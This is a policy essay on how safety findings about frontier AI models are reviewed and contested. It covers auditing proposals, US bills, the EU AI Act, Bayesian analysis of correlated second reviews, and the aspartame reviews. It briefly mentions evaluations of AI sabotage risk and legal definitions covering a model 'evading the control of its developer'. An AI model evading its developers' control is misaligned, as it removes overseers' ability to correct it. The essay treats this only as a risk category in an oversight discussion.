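Each of these reviews had its own terms, largely set by the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such arrangements with standard audits by private organisations. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because a model can cause harm even if it never goes on sale.

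The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It also recommends that the leading developers soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess its risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. METR's review of Anthropic probably belongs near AAL-1, because METR saw confidential material but mostly had to trust Anthropic's answers. In the 2025 review, METR had tried to test such answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview.

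Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues list models' inner workings, training processes, computing power use, governance records and staff interviews. For the most sensitive items, a few auditors might read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise material that no auditor could see directly. The second method looks risky after the experience at OpenAI, where the investigators could at least check the summaries against the original transcripts.

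To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties to developers and wait a set period before moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, which would address one of the gaps in DeepMind's safety case.

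Several of the paper's authors work at METR, SaferAI and other organisations that already assess AI developers, so they may benefit if the idea catches on. According to the paper, its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### Who pays, who invites and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues accept this and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Company payment does not always bias a review. Searle paid for the aspartame audit and GSK paid for Duke's work, and neither reviewer behaved like an advocate. A reviewer that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access, which the developer can withhold if it finds the reviewer too harsh. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR acknowledged that concern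 about discouraging future invitations had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

A developer's power to invite its reviewers may be a bigger problem than the fee. The developer can decide whether to have a review at all, who will do it and which questions they may answer, and it has the least reason to invite review of the findings it trusts least. Invited reviewers can push back, as they did when they persuaded OpenAI to release more transcripts. Uninvited reviewers can also work from published material, as Barrett's team did, but only if the developer publishes, so the more open companies attract most of the criticism. Barrett and colleagues worried that their own review might discourage others from sharing safety cases. Voluntary standards can do little about a developer that declines review, which is one argument for involving governments,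 whether through licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) or agreements like the White House accord of September 2026.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, since publishing the details of a model's training would help competitors and publishing some safety information would help attackers. But this secrecy means readers have to trust the reviewer about evidence they cannot see. In its 2026 review of Anthropic, for example, METR dropped some criticisms because of private explanations that it could not repeat in full.

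Reviewers can reduce this problem by reporting on what is withheld and why. METR examined each of the five passages that Anthropic had withheld and said whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the public lost much, and whether the passage affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Readers of NASA's report on Toyota's software got no comparable guide to its redacted pages. Barrett and colleagues say that a developer should at least disclose when confidential evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Under the auditing proposal, the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, so the executives whose decision was under review could not keep an unfavourable conclusion to themselves.

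## Rules and bills for contesting a government finding on an AI model

A developer can set many of the terms when it invites outside reviewers, but it has much less control when a government decides that its model is dangerous. As of December 2026, US law offers few ways to contest such a decision. Anthropic got Claude Fable 5 back on sale by negotiating. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against it allow an appeal under Part 756 of the Export Administration Regulations, but the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, decides it. Anthropic would have had to ask him to overrule his boss, Howard Lutnick. Bills in Congress would create special procedures for AI models, and the European Union's procedure took effect in August.

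### A voluntary review under unpublished rules

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The tests are classified, and agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate".

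The order provides no appeal against the NSA director's decision and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In theory developers don't need an appeal, because they can decline to take part and the order rules out using the review as a mandatory licence. But the order also left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5. A developer that ignores the reviewers' concerns could therefore still face government action. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of *The Many Open Questions*.

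Agencies had 60 days to work out the details and produced a seven-page framework, dated 31 July, which the government has not published. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain it, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. A White House spokesperson replied that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

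On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists national security and the confidentiality of official deliberations among the reasons for withholding the framework itself. Another 28 records identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, and the government says it took those names from AI companies' confidential customer lists. The government also withheld a draft of the executive order, which it had identified as the record covering the legal authority for the review. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it examined in November.

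Outsiders cannot check whether the framework includes a way to appeal. Secrecy is easier to justify for classified tests and customer lists than for rules about who decides, how quickly, and whether a developer can ask for a second opinion.

### The accord, CAISSI and the courts

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The reported terms give auditors no role in disputes over government findings, though an auditor's report might help a company contest one. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

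CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre formerly called CAISI, is poorly placed to act as an independent reviewer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The centre would benefit from both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director.

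The claim about the reporting line comes from two unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Even if the claim is wrong, CAISSI would still belong to the department whose orders it might have to review. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on models. Developers can show it their evidence, as Anthropic did in June, but they have no public procedure for making it rule on a dispute or give reasons.

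A developer can also sue. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that on 28 August a federal judge found the government's measures against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute "illegal and baseless". A court had already blocked those measures before August. But the dispute began over contract terms, not the safety of a model. A judge would probably defer more to the government if it had tested a model and predicted a serious cyberattack.

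### When the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

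The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property losses exceed $1 billion. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
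- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, might not work well under this definition. The bill excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are both foundation models. Anthropic could still argue that help from a general-purpose model sold to the public is publicly available. It could also argue that finding minor flaws would not come close to causing a billion-dollar loss.

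Before making a formal finding, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official appointed by the Secretary. The Under Secretary could not veto the order. The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the department had published methods for assessing the risk, it would also have to apply them and attach the results. This would give the department an incentive not to publish any methods, because it could then avoid the technical assessment.

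In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the risk, information that Anthropic did not have in June.

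| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order and its basis to Congress | 3 days after issuing it |
| Developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving it |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the developer receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
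| Final order lapses | 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days after receiving it |

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day would have a decision by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse by day 37 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a finding based on the facts at that time.

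### The hearing and the court

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The developer would get all the information the Secretary relied on, and this part of the bill makes no exception for classified material. That would be a large improvement on what happened in June, when Anthropic had to guess which report had caused the order.

The Secretary's burden may be lighter than the phrase "adequate evidence" suggests. Section 8 does not define the phrase, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation uses it in its rules for suspending government contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the bill that way, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not real. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer and make the final determination, so the hearing would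 be a reconsideration by the same department.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The court would have to move quickly and set a schedule within 10 days. Suing would not suspend the order. The court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, the deferential standard that courts usually apply to agencies' decisions.

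Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks. A provisional order of that length would have ended before any court could review the evidence for it, and possibly before the hearing decision. The public would still have learned more than it did, because the department would have to publish its reasons for rescinding the order and explain any redactions. Provisional orders would go to Congress, but the bill does not require the department to publish them.

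The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could immediately sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. This would stop officials from using export law to avoid that procedure, but only if they gave catastrophic risk as a substantial reason. An official who cited Chinese access to the model, or a danger below the billion-dollar threshold, could argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have fewer protections against an order based on a smaller risk than against one based on a catastrophic risk.

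### Independent verification organizations

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess developers' safety measures. Every very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an IVO. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the IVO would have access to unredacted records at any time.

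An IVO would report to the developer that hired it and to the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable report, it would have seven days to send a new one. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

An IVO might be lenient because the developer hires it. But it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The bill does not specifically list false alarms as grounds for revocation. An IVO that was unsure might therefore prefer to report a danger, and a developer that thought the report was mistaken would need somebody else to check it.

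The bill would not have a scientific body re-examine disputed findings about models. Its expert panels would advise the Under Secretary only on granting and revoking IVO licences. The nearest thing to a scientific re-examination is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. A different IVO running its own tests would bring both new people and new evidence. But the developer has no right to demand an extra assessment, and the Secretary can suspend a model without one. Smaller frontier developers could receive an emergency order without having an IVO.

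Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism is reasonable, since suspension is a drastic remedy for a problem that an IVO may have reported months before. But the high threshold does protect developers from losing a product over a minor flaw. A power to order specific repairs, with the same hearing, might satisfy both sides.

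The bill also restricts state laws on AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though these restrictions may change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte. Unless Congress passes H.R. 9925 before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

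### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill to members of Congress. Politico revealed the proposal on 16 October, and CNA carries a Reuters account of it, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Its list of dangers is shorter than the Act's, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

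The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, the department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other part of the government could act. The judge would have no earlier decision to defer to, and so might examine the evidence more closely than a judge under the FRONTIER Act, who would review a decision the Secretary had already made. The published accounts do not give the standard of proof, which would largely determine how much protection this process offered.

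The model would presumably stay available while the judge considered the request. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay could be short, but officials would need to have their evidence ready by then. Like the jury in the Toyota trial, the judge would also have to choose between the two sides' experts without having a scientific background.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticised the narrow conditions for stopping a model and pointed out that AI companies could pay their evaluators. The draft would bar payment that depended on the result, but an evaluator might still want to keep the client. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. It has an obvious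 interest in requiring a judge's approval because it had just lost two models to an order issued without it, though that interest doesn't make the requirement a bad idea.

### The American AI Security Act: the NSA decides first

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that might enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

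This deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it doesn't help a developer that thinks a timely NSA finding is wrong. MeriTalk describes no hearing or second reviewer for such a dispute. The NSA would also be poorly placed to review its own finding, particularly after its reported part in the case against Fable 5.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is probably right about clearances, since tests for the most dangerous capabilities may depend on classified knowledge. But that is a reason to give cleared reviewers from outside the NSA access to its evidence, rather than to have no second review. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", but its mandatory review would be a large departure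 from Trump's executive order. The bill went to two House committees in November and, like H.R. 9925, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### The EU AI Act: scientists raise the alarm

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives independent scientists a formal role at the start of a dispute. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, Article 90 lets it send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must give its facts and reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on the alert.

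If the Commission takes up the matter, it can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to conduct it, who may come from the scientific panel. The people who issued the alert could then be testing whether they were right, and a provider that wanted new reviewers would have grounds to object. The Commission could avoid this by choosing panel members who had not worked on the alert.

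Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer its own fixes. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar bargain over Fable 5, but without a legal procedure for recording it. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses a measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

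Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's rules on product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before imposing it. In an urgent case, the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission reviews its own decision, as the deciding authority does in a hearing under the FRONTIER Act.

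Providers can separately contest the label "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to warrant the label. If the Commission itself applied the label, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission decides in both cases.

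A provider that still disagrees usually has two months to go to the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase one. For other measures, they review whether the Commission acted lawfully. The parties will probably first argue over whether a "request" for measures under Article 93 can be challenged at all, since only acts with binding legal effects can be, although the threat of a fine makes such a request hard to see as optional.

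EU judges allow the Commission considerable discretion in complex technical assessments. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. The Court's 2024 ruling on the alcohol treatment Hopveus could also help a provider if one of the experts who evaluated its model had ties to a competitor. Neither case establishes how closely judges will examine tests of an AI model. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and cases in the General Court commonly take more than a year. Bringing a case does not suspend the measure, so a provider that wants its model back on sale quickly would have to ask the court for a suspension and win it.

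## When a second review that agrees with the first adds weight

The Duke doctors agreed with the committee that first judged rosiglitazone's main safety trial. NASA, like NHTSA, found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, and METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. In each case, the second review supports the original finding only to the extent that it was more likely to agree if the finding was right than if it was wrong. If the reviewers would have agreed either way, their agreement adds no evidence, however distinguished they are.

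### Where the rule comes from

Let U mean that the product is unsafe, S that it is safe, C1 that the first review clears it, and C2 that the second review clears it. P(U) is the probability, before any review, that the product is unsafe. P(C1 | U) is the probability that the first review clears an unsafe product.

There are two ways to calculate the probability that the product is unsafe and the first review clears it. One is P(U) × P(C1 | U), and the other is P(C1) × P(U | C1). The two must be equal, and dividing both by P(C1) gives Bayes' theorem:

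P(U | C1) = P(U) × P(C1 | U) ÷ P(C1)

The same equation holds for S. Dividing the equation for U by the equation for S removes P(C1) and leaves the odds that the product is unsafe:

P(U | C1) ÷ P(S | C1) = [P(U) ÷ P(S)] × [P(C1 | U) ÷ P(C1 | S)]

If the second review also clears the product, the odds change again. The new multiplier is:

P(C2 | U, C1) ÷ P(C2 | S, C1)

The top of this fraction is the chance that the second review agrees when the first was wrong, and the bottom is the chance that it agrees when the first was right. If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

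### Two clearances that look alike

Suppose a product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before any review, or odds of 1 to 4. A review clears a safe product 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent of the time. One clearance therefore multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, which lowers them to 1 to 12, a 7.7 per cent chance that the product is unsafe. A second, independent clearance lowers them to 1 to 36, or 2.7 per cent.

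Now suppose that the second reviewer repeats the first one's answer 80 per cent of the time and judges independently the rest of the time. This reviewer will agree with a mistaken clearance 86 per cent of the time and with a correct one 98 per cent of the time. The multiplier is 0.86 ÷ 0.98, or 0.88, so the chance that the product is unsafe falls only to 6.8 per cent, although an outsider sees the same two passed reviews as when the second reviewer is fully independent.

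A reviewer who usually follows the first can add a lot by disagreeing, even when its agreement would add little. Such a reviewer contradicts a mistaken clearance 14 per cent of the time and a correct one 2 per cent of the time, a ratio of seven to one. The ratio is the same for an independent reviewer (70 per cent to 10 per cent), so a disagreement from either raises the chance that the product is unsafe from 7.7 per cent to 37 per cent. For example, if doctors paid by GSK had found extra heart attacks among rosiglitazone patients, hardly anyone would have suspected them of bias.

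These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any regulator or review board. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing two possible reviews of the same finding, since it is often clear which would be more likely to expose a mistake.

### Choosing which reviews to have, and which to show

The calculation also assumes that people see every review. Suppose a maker sends an unsafe product to three independent reviewers, each with a 70 per cent chance of refusing it. The chance that all three refuse is 34.3 per cent, so the maker has a 65.7 per cent chance of getting at least one clearance that it can publish.

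A reader who sees that one clearance and thinks it was the only review will put the chance of danger at 7.7 per cent. A reader who knows that the maker commissioned three reviews and would publish any clearance should put it at 14.1 per cent. If that reader then learns that the other two reviewers refused to clear the product, the figure rises to 80 per cent. One simple protection is to announce a review in advance, as METR did with its review of Anthropic.

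Rules about who may ask for a second review can have a similar effect even if no one hides anything. The next table uses the same error rates and assumes that the second review is independent and that its decision is final.

| Who can ask for a second review | Unsafe products cleared | Safe products blocked | Chance that a cleared product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 10% | 7.7% |
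| The maker, who contests every refusal | 51% | 1% | 11.4% |
| Objectors, who contest every clearance | 9% | 19% | 2.7% |

If only the maker can request a second review, a clearance is less reassuring than it would be with no second review. The EMA's re-examinations, which only companies can request, probably have a much smaller effect because mostly the same people vote again. Letting only objectors request a second review makes a clearance more reassuring but blocks nearly twice as many safe products. Which arrangement is better depends on how bad it would be to clear an unsafe product compared with blocking a safe one.

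### What two reviews can share

Two reviews can share data, methods, assumptions, staff or funding. Shared data limit what any number of reviewers can achieve. Suppose 20 of 100 products are unsafe, and in a fifth of the unsafe cases a flaw like the leaking duct in the repellent study hid the harm. Reviewers who read the data perfectly would still clear 84 products, of which four, or 4.8 per cent, were unsafe. More perfect readings of the same data would not change that figure. A new study with an independent one-in-five chance of hiding the harm would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

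Shared assumptions are harder to notice because reviewers may not think of them as choices. Toxicologists conventionally set an additive's acceptable daily intake by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by 100. If dividing by 100 is not enough for some additive, every agency that follows the convention will set its limit too high, and each will find the others' figures reassuring.

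Staff who made the first finding may want to defend it, and they will probably find the same arguments persuasive a second time. Shared funding does not alter data by itself, but it can influence which questions anyone studies and which reviewers get more work. The kinds of second review differ in which errors they can catch:

| Second review | Errors it can catch | Errors it will probably miss |
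|---|---|---|
| New people reread the same records | Misread slides, misclassified events, bad arithmetic | Anything that nobody recorded |
| New people reanalyse the same data | Unsuitable statistics, unreasonable assumptions | Faults in how the data were collected |
| The same laboratory repeats the study | A result due to chance | Faults in its equipment, habits or honesty |
| Another laboratory follows the same plan | Chance, carelessness, fraud | Faults in the plan |
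| Another laboratory runs a different kind of study | Most of the above | Harm that neither kind of study can detect |

The reviews lower in the table tend to cost more and take longer. The cheapest one is the right choice if the dispute is about whether a pathologist misread some slides.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Philosophers have debated a related idea, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind, other things being equal. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which the thesis fails.

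In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true. An instrument is reliable with probability *r*. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. The two instruments confirm the hypothesis more strongly only if (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is less than one half.

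For example, suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a chemical is toxic. Only one laboratory in five is competent, and the rest say "toxic" at random a fifth of the time. Here *r* and *a* are both 0.2, and (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is 0.64. The regulator should be 84 per cent sure that the chemical is toxic if two separate laboratories each say so, and 88 per cent sure if a single laboratory says so in two separate tests. An incompetent laboratory would say "toxic" twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time, so a laboratory that does so is probably competent.

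This is a counterexample to the thesis but is consistent with the rule about agreement. After a mistaken first report, the same laboratory is slightly more likely to agree than a new one (20 per cent against 16). After a correct first report, it is much more likely to agree (64 per cent against 36). The second difference outweighs the first, so agreement from the same laboratory is stronger evidence that the first report was correct.

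The counterexample also matters little for safety clearances, where the usual worry is a lax reviewer who clears most products whatever the evidence. If such a reviewer clears more than half of them, 1 − *a* is below one half, and so is (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*). In this model, a clearance from a second independent reviewer is then always worth more than a second clearance from the same one.

Bovens and Hartmann also show, more worryingly for regulators, that when a laboratory tests two different consequences of a hypothesis and reports finding both, the second report can make the hypothesis less likely than it was after the first. For example, a laboratory with an even chance of being competent might look for two side effects, each of which would occur half the time if the product were harmful and a tenth of the time if it were not. An incompetent laboratory would report any side effect 90 per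 cent of the time. If the product has an even chance of being harmful, the first report raises that chance to 58 per cent, but the second lowers it to 56, because it makes it more likely that the laboratory is incompetent and would report side effects whether or not they occurred. A regulator might reasonably have the same doubt about a laboratory that has passed every product it has been sent.

Randomisers are an odd model of bad reviewers, who are more often consistently biased. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced them with instruments that always err in the same direction. A repeated answer from one instrument is then no evidence of whether it is reliable, and the thesis holds again, at least when comparing complete independence with none. The exceptions reappeared when Claveau allowed for partial independence, which most real reviews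 have.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguished variety in sources' reasons for error from variety in the aspects of the hypothesis they test. With biased sources, two positive reports were always more convincing when the reasons for error were completely separate than when they were fully shared. Testing different aspects did not always help, even when the sources were probably reliable. Two positive reports of effects that seldom occur, even if the hypothesis is true, can look more like bias than confirmation. They concluded that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

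Both kinds of model still treat an unreliable source as uninformative. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, a 2023 paper, criticizes this assumption and models reliability and unreliability differently. Real reviewers are rarely perfect or useless, so the exceptions are best taken as a warning against counting differences between reviews without asking which mistakes those differences would expose.

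### Aspartame after 1981

Official bodies have reviewed aspartame many times since Commissioner Hayes approved it. In December 2013, a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that the sweetener posed no safety concern at the existing European limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The panel did not have to rely on the FDA for any of its evidence. Two EFSA scientists, Kass and Lodi, write in *Letter to the editor regarding the article ‘EFSA’s toxicological assessment of aspartame’* that the panel called publicly for data, searched the literature and relied mainly on original studies instead of endorsing earlier assessments. The panel therefore brought new reviewers and three decades of newer research to the question.

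EFSA's review also included much of the old research. Millstone and Dawson (2020), in *Why did EFSA not reduce its ADI for aspartame*, point out that the panel's report cited all 15 of the Searle studies that the FDA had singled out for audit in the 1970s. In 2011, Millstone had sent EFSA 27 documents about how Searle ran and reported those studies. The panel cited only the report by the UAREP pathologists, which it took as authenticating 12 of the studies. Kass and Lodi defend leaving out "third party anecdotal evidence" such as memos, letters and congressional hearings. Millstone and Dawson reply that ten of the documents were official FDA records.

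The FDA's board and Hayes also relied partly on UAREP's audit. If the pathologists missed something important, all three reviews share the mistake, and their agreement on this point adds little to the evidence from the audit alone.

However, the disputed studies were only part of EFSA's evidence. By Millstone and Dawson's own count, the panel treated as reliable 62 studies that found no harm, and only five of these were among the disputed 15. A regulator could discard those five and still have 57. That is somewhat reassuring, although a simple count weights a quick test on bacteria the same as a two-year study of cancer in rats.

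Millstone and Dawson's main criticism, which they first published in 2019, is that the panel applied stricter standards to studies that suggested harm. EFSA disputes their figures:

| | Studies counted | Treated as reliable | Treated as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm found, Millstone and Dawson's count | 81 | 62 (77%) | 19 (23%) |
| No harm found, EFSA's count | 78 | 51 (65%) | 27 (35%) |
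| Possible harm found, Millstone and Dawson's count | 73 | 0 | 73 (100%) |
| Possible harm found, EFSA's count | 37 | 21 (57%) | 16 (43%) |

If Millstone and Dawson are right, EFSA's agreement with earlier reviews adds almost no weight, because a panel that dismisses every sign of harm will clear a product whether or not it is safe. If EFSA is right, the panel was only slightly stricter with the studies that suggested harm, and its agreement adds much more weight.

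A lopsided count does not prove bias. If aspartame is safe, most studies that suggest harm are false alarms, and a fair panel should reject more of them. Millstone and Dawson also counted a study as suggesting harm if even one of its measurements did. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated measurements at the usual 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Millstone and Dawson's specific examples are more persuasive than their totals. In one, the panel accepted a reassuring study of chromosome damage that lacked a standard measure of cell division, but rejected a worrying study partly for lacking the same measure. The panel also objected that the animals in the worrying study had received a mixture of sweeteners.

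EFSA could settle much of this by publishing its classification of each study. Millstone and Dawson published theirs, while Kass and Lodi gave only totals and did not explain why they counted half as many studies suggesting harm. Millstone and Dawson sent EFSA a blank table to fill in. They also asked why, if 21 of those studies were reliable, the panel had not lowered the limit. EFSA had partly answered this in a 2014 letter to Millstone, writing that the adverse effects typically appeared above the dose it considered harmless in animals. Without EFSA's classifications, nobody outside the agency can check whether that was true of all 21.

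In 2023, two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed aspartame within a month of each other. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) kept the daily limit it had set in 1981, 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed it, according to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023).

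These conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. IARC assesses how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at all, and JECFA assesses how likely harm is at the amounts people eat. IARC found "limited" evidence, its term for results that chance, bias or some other factor could still explain. JECFA found no convincing evidence of harm. Both thought the animal studies suggesting cancer had serious weaknesses, so they disagreed less than their headline conclusions suggest.

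Their press release called the two reviews "independent but complementary". By the standard of this section, they were only partly independent. IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024) explains that the two programmes shared results from literature searches and that staff from each joined the other's meeting. Three of JECFA's experts also attended IARC's meeting as observers. The reviews used many of the same studies because EFSA had published the previously unpublished reports it collected in 2011, as IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) describes. This cooperation probably helped both bodies avoid overlooking evidence, but it also means their shared view of the animal studies should count as less than two separate opinions.

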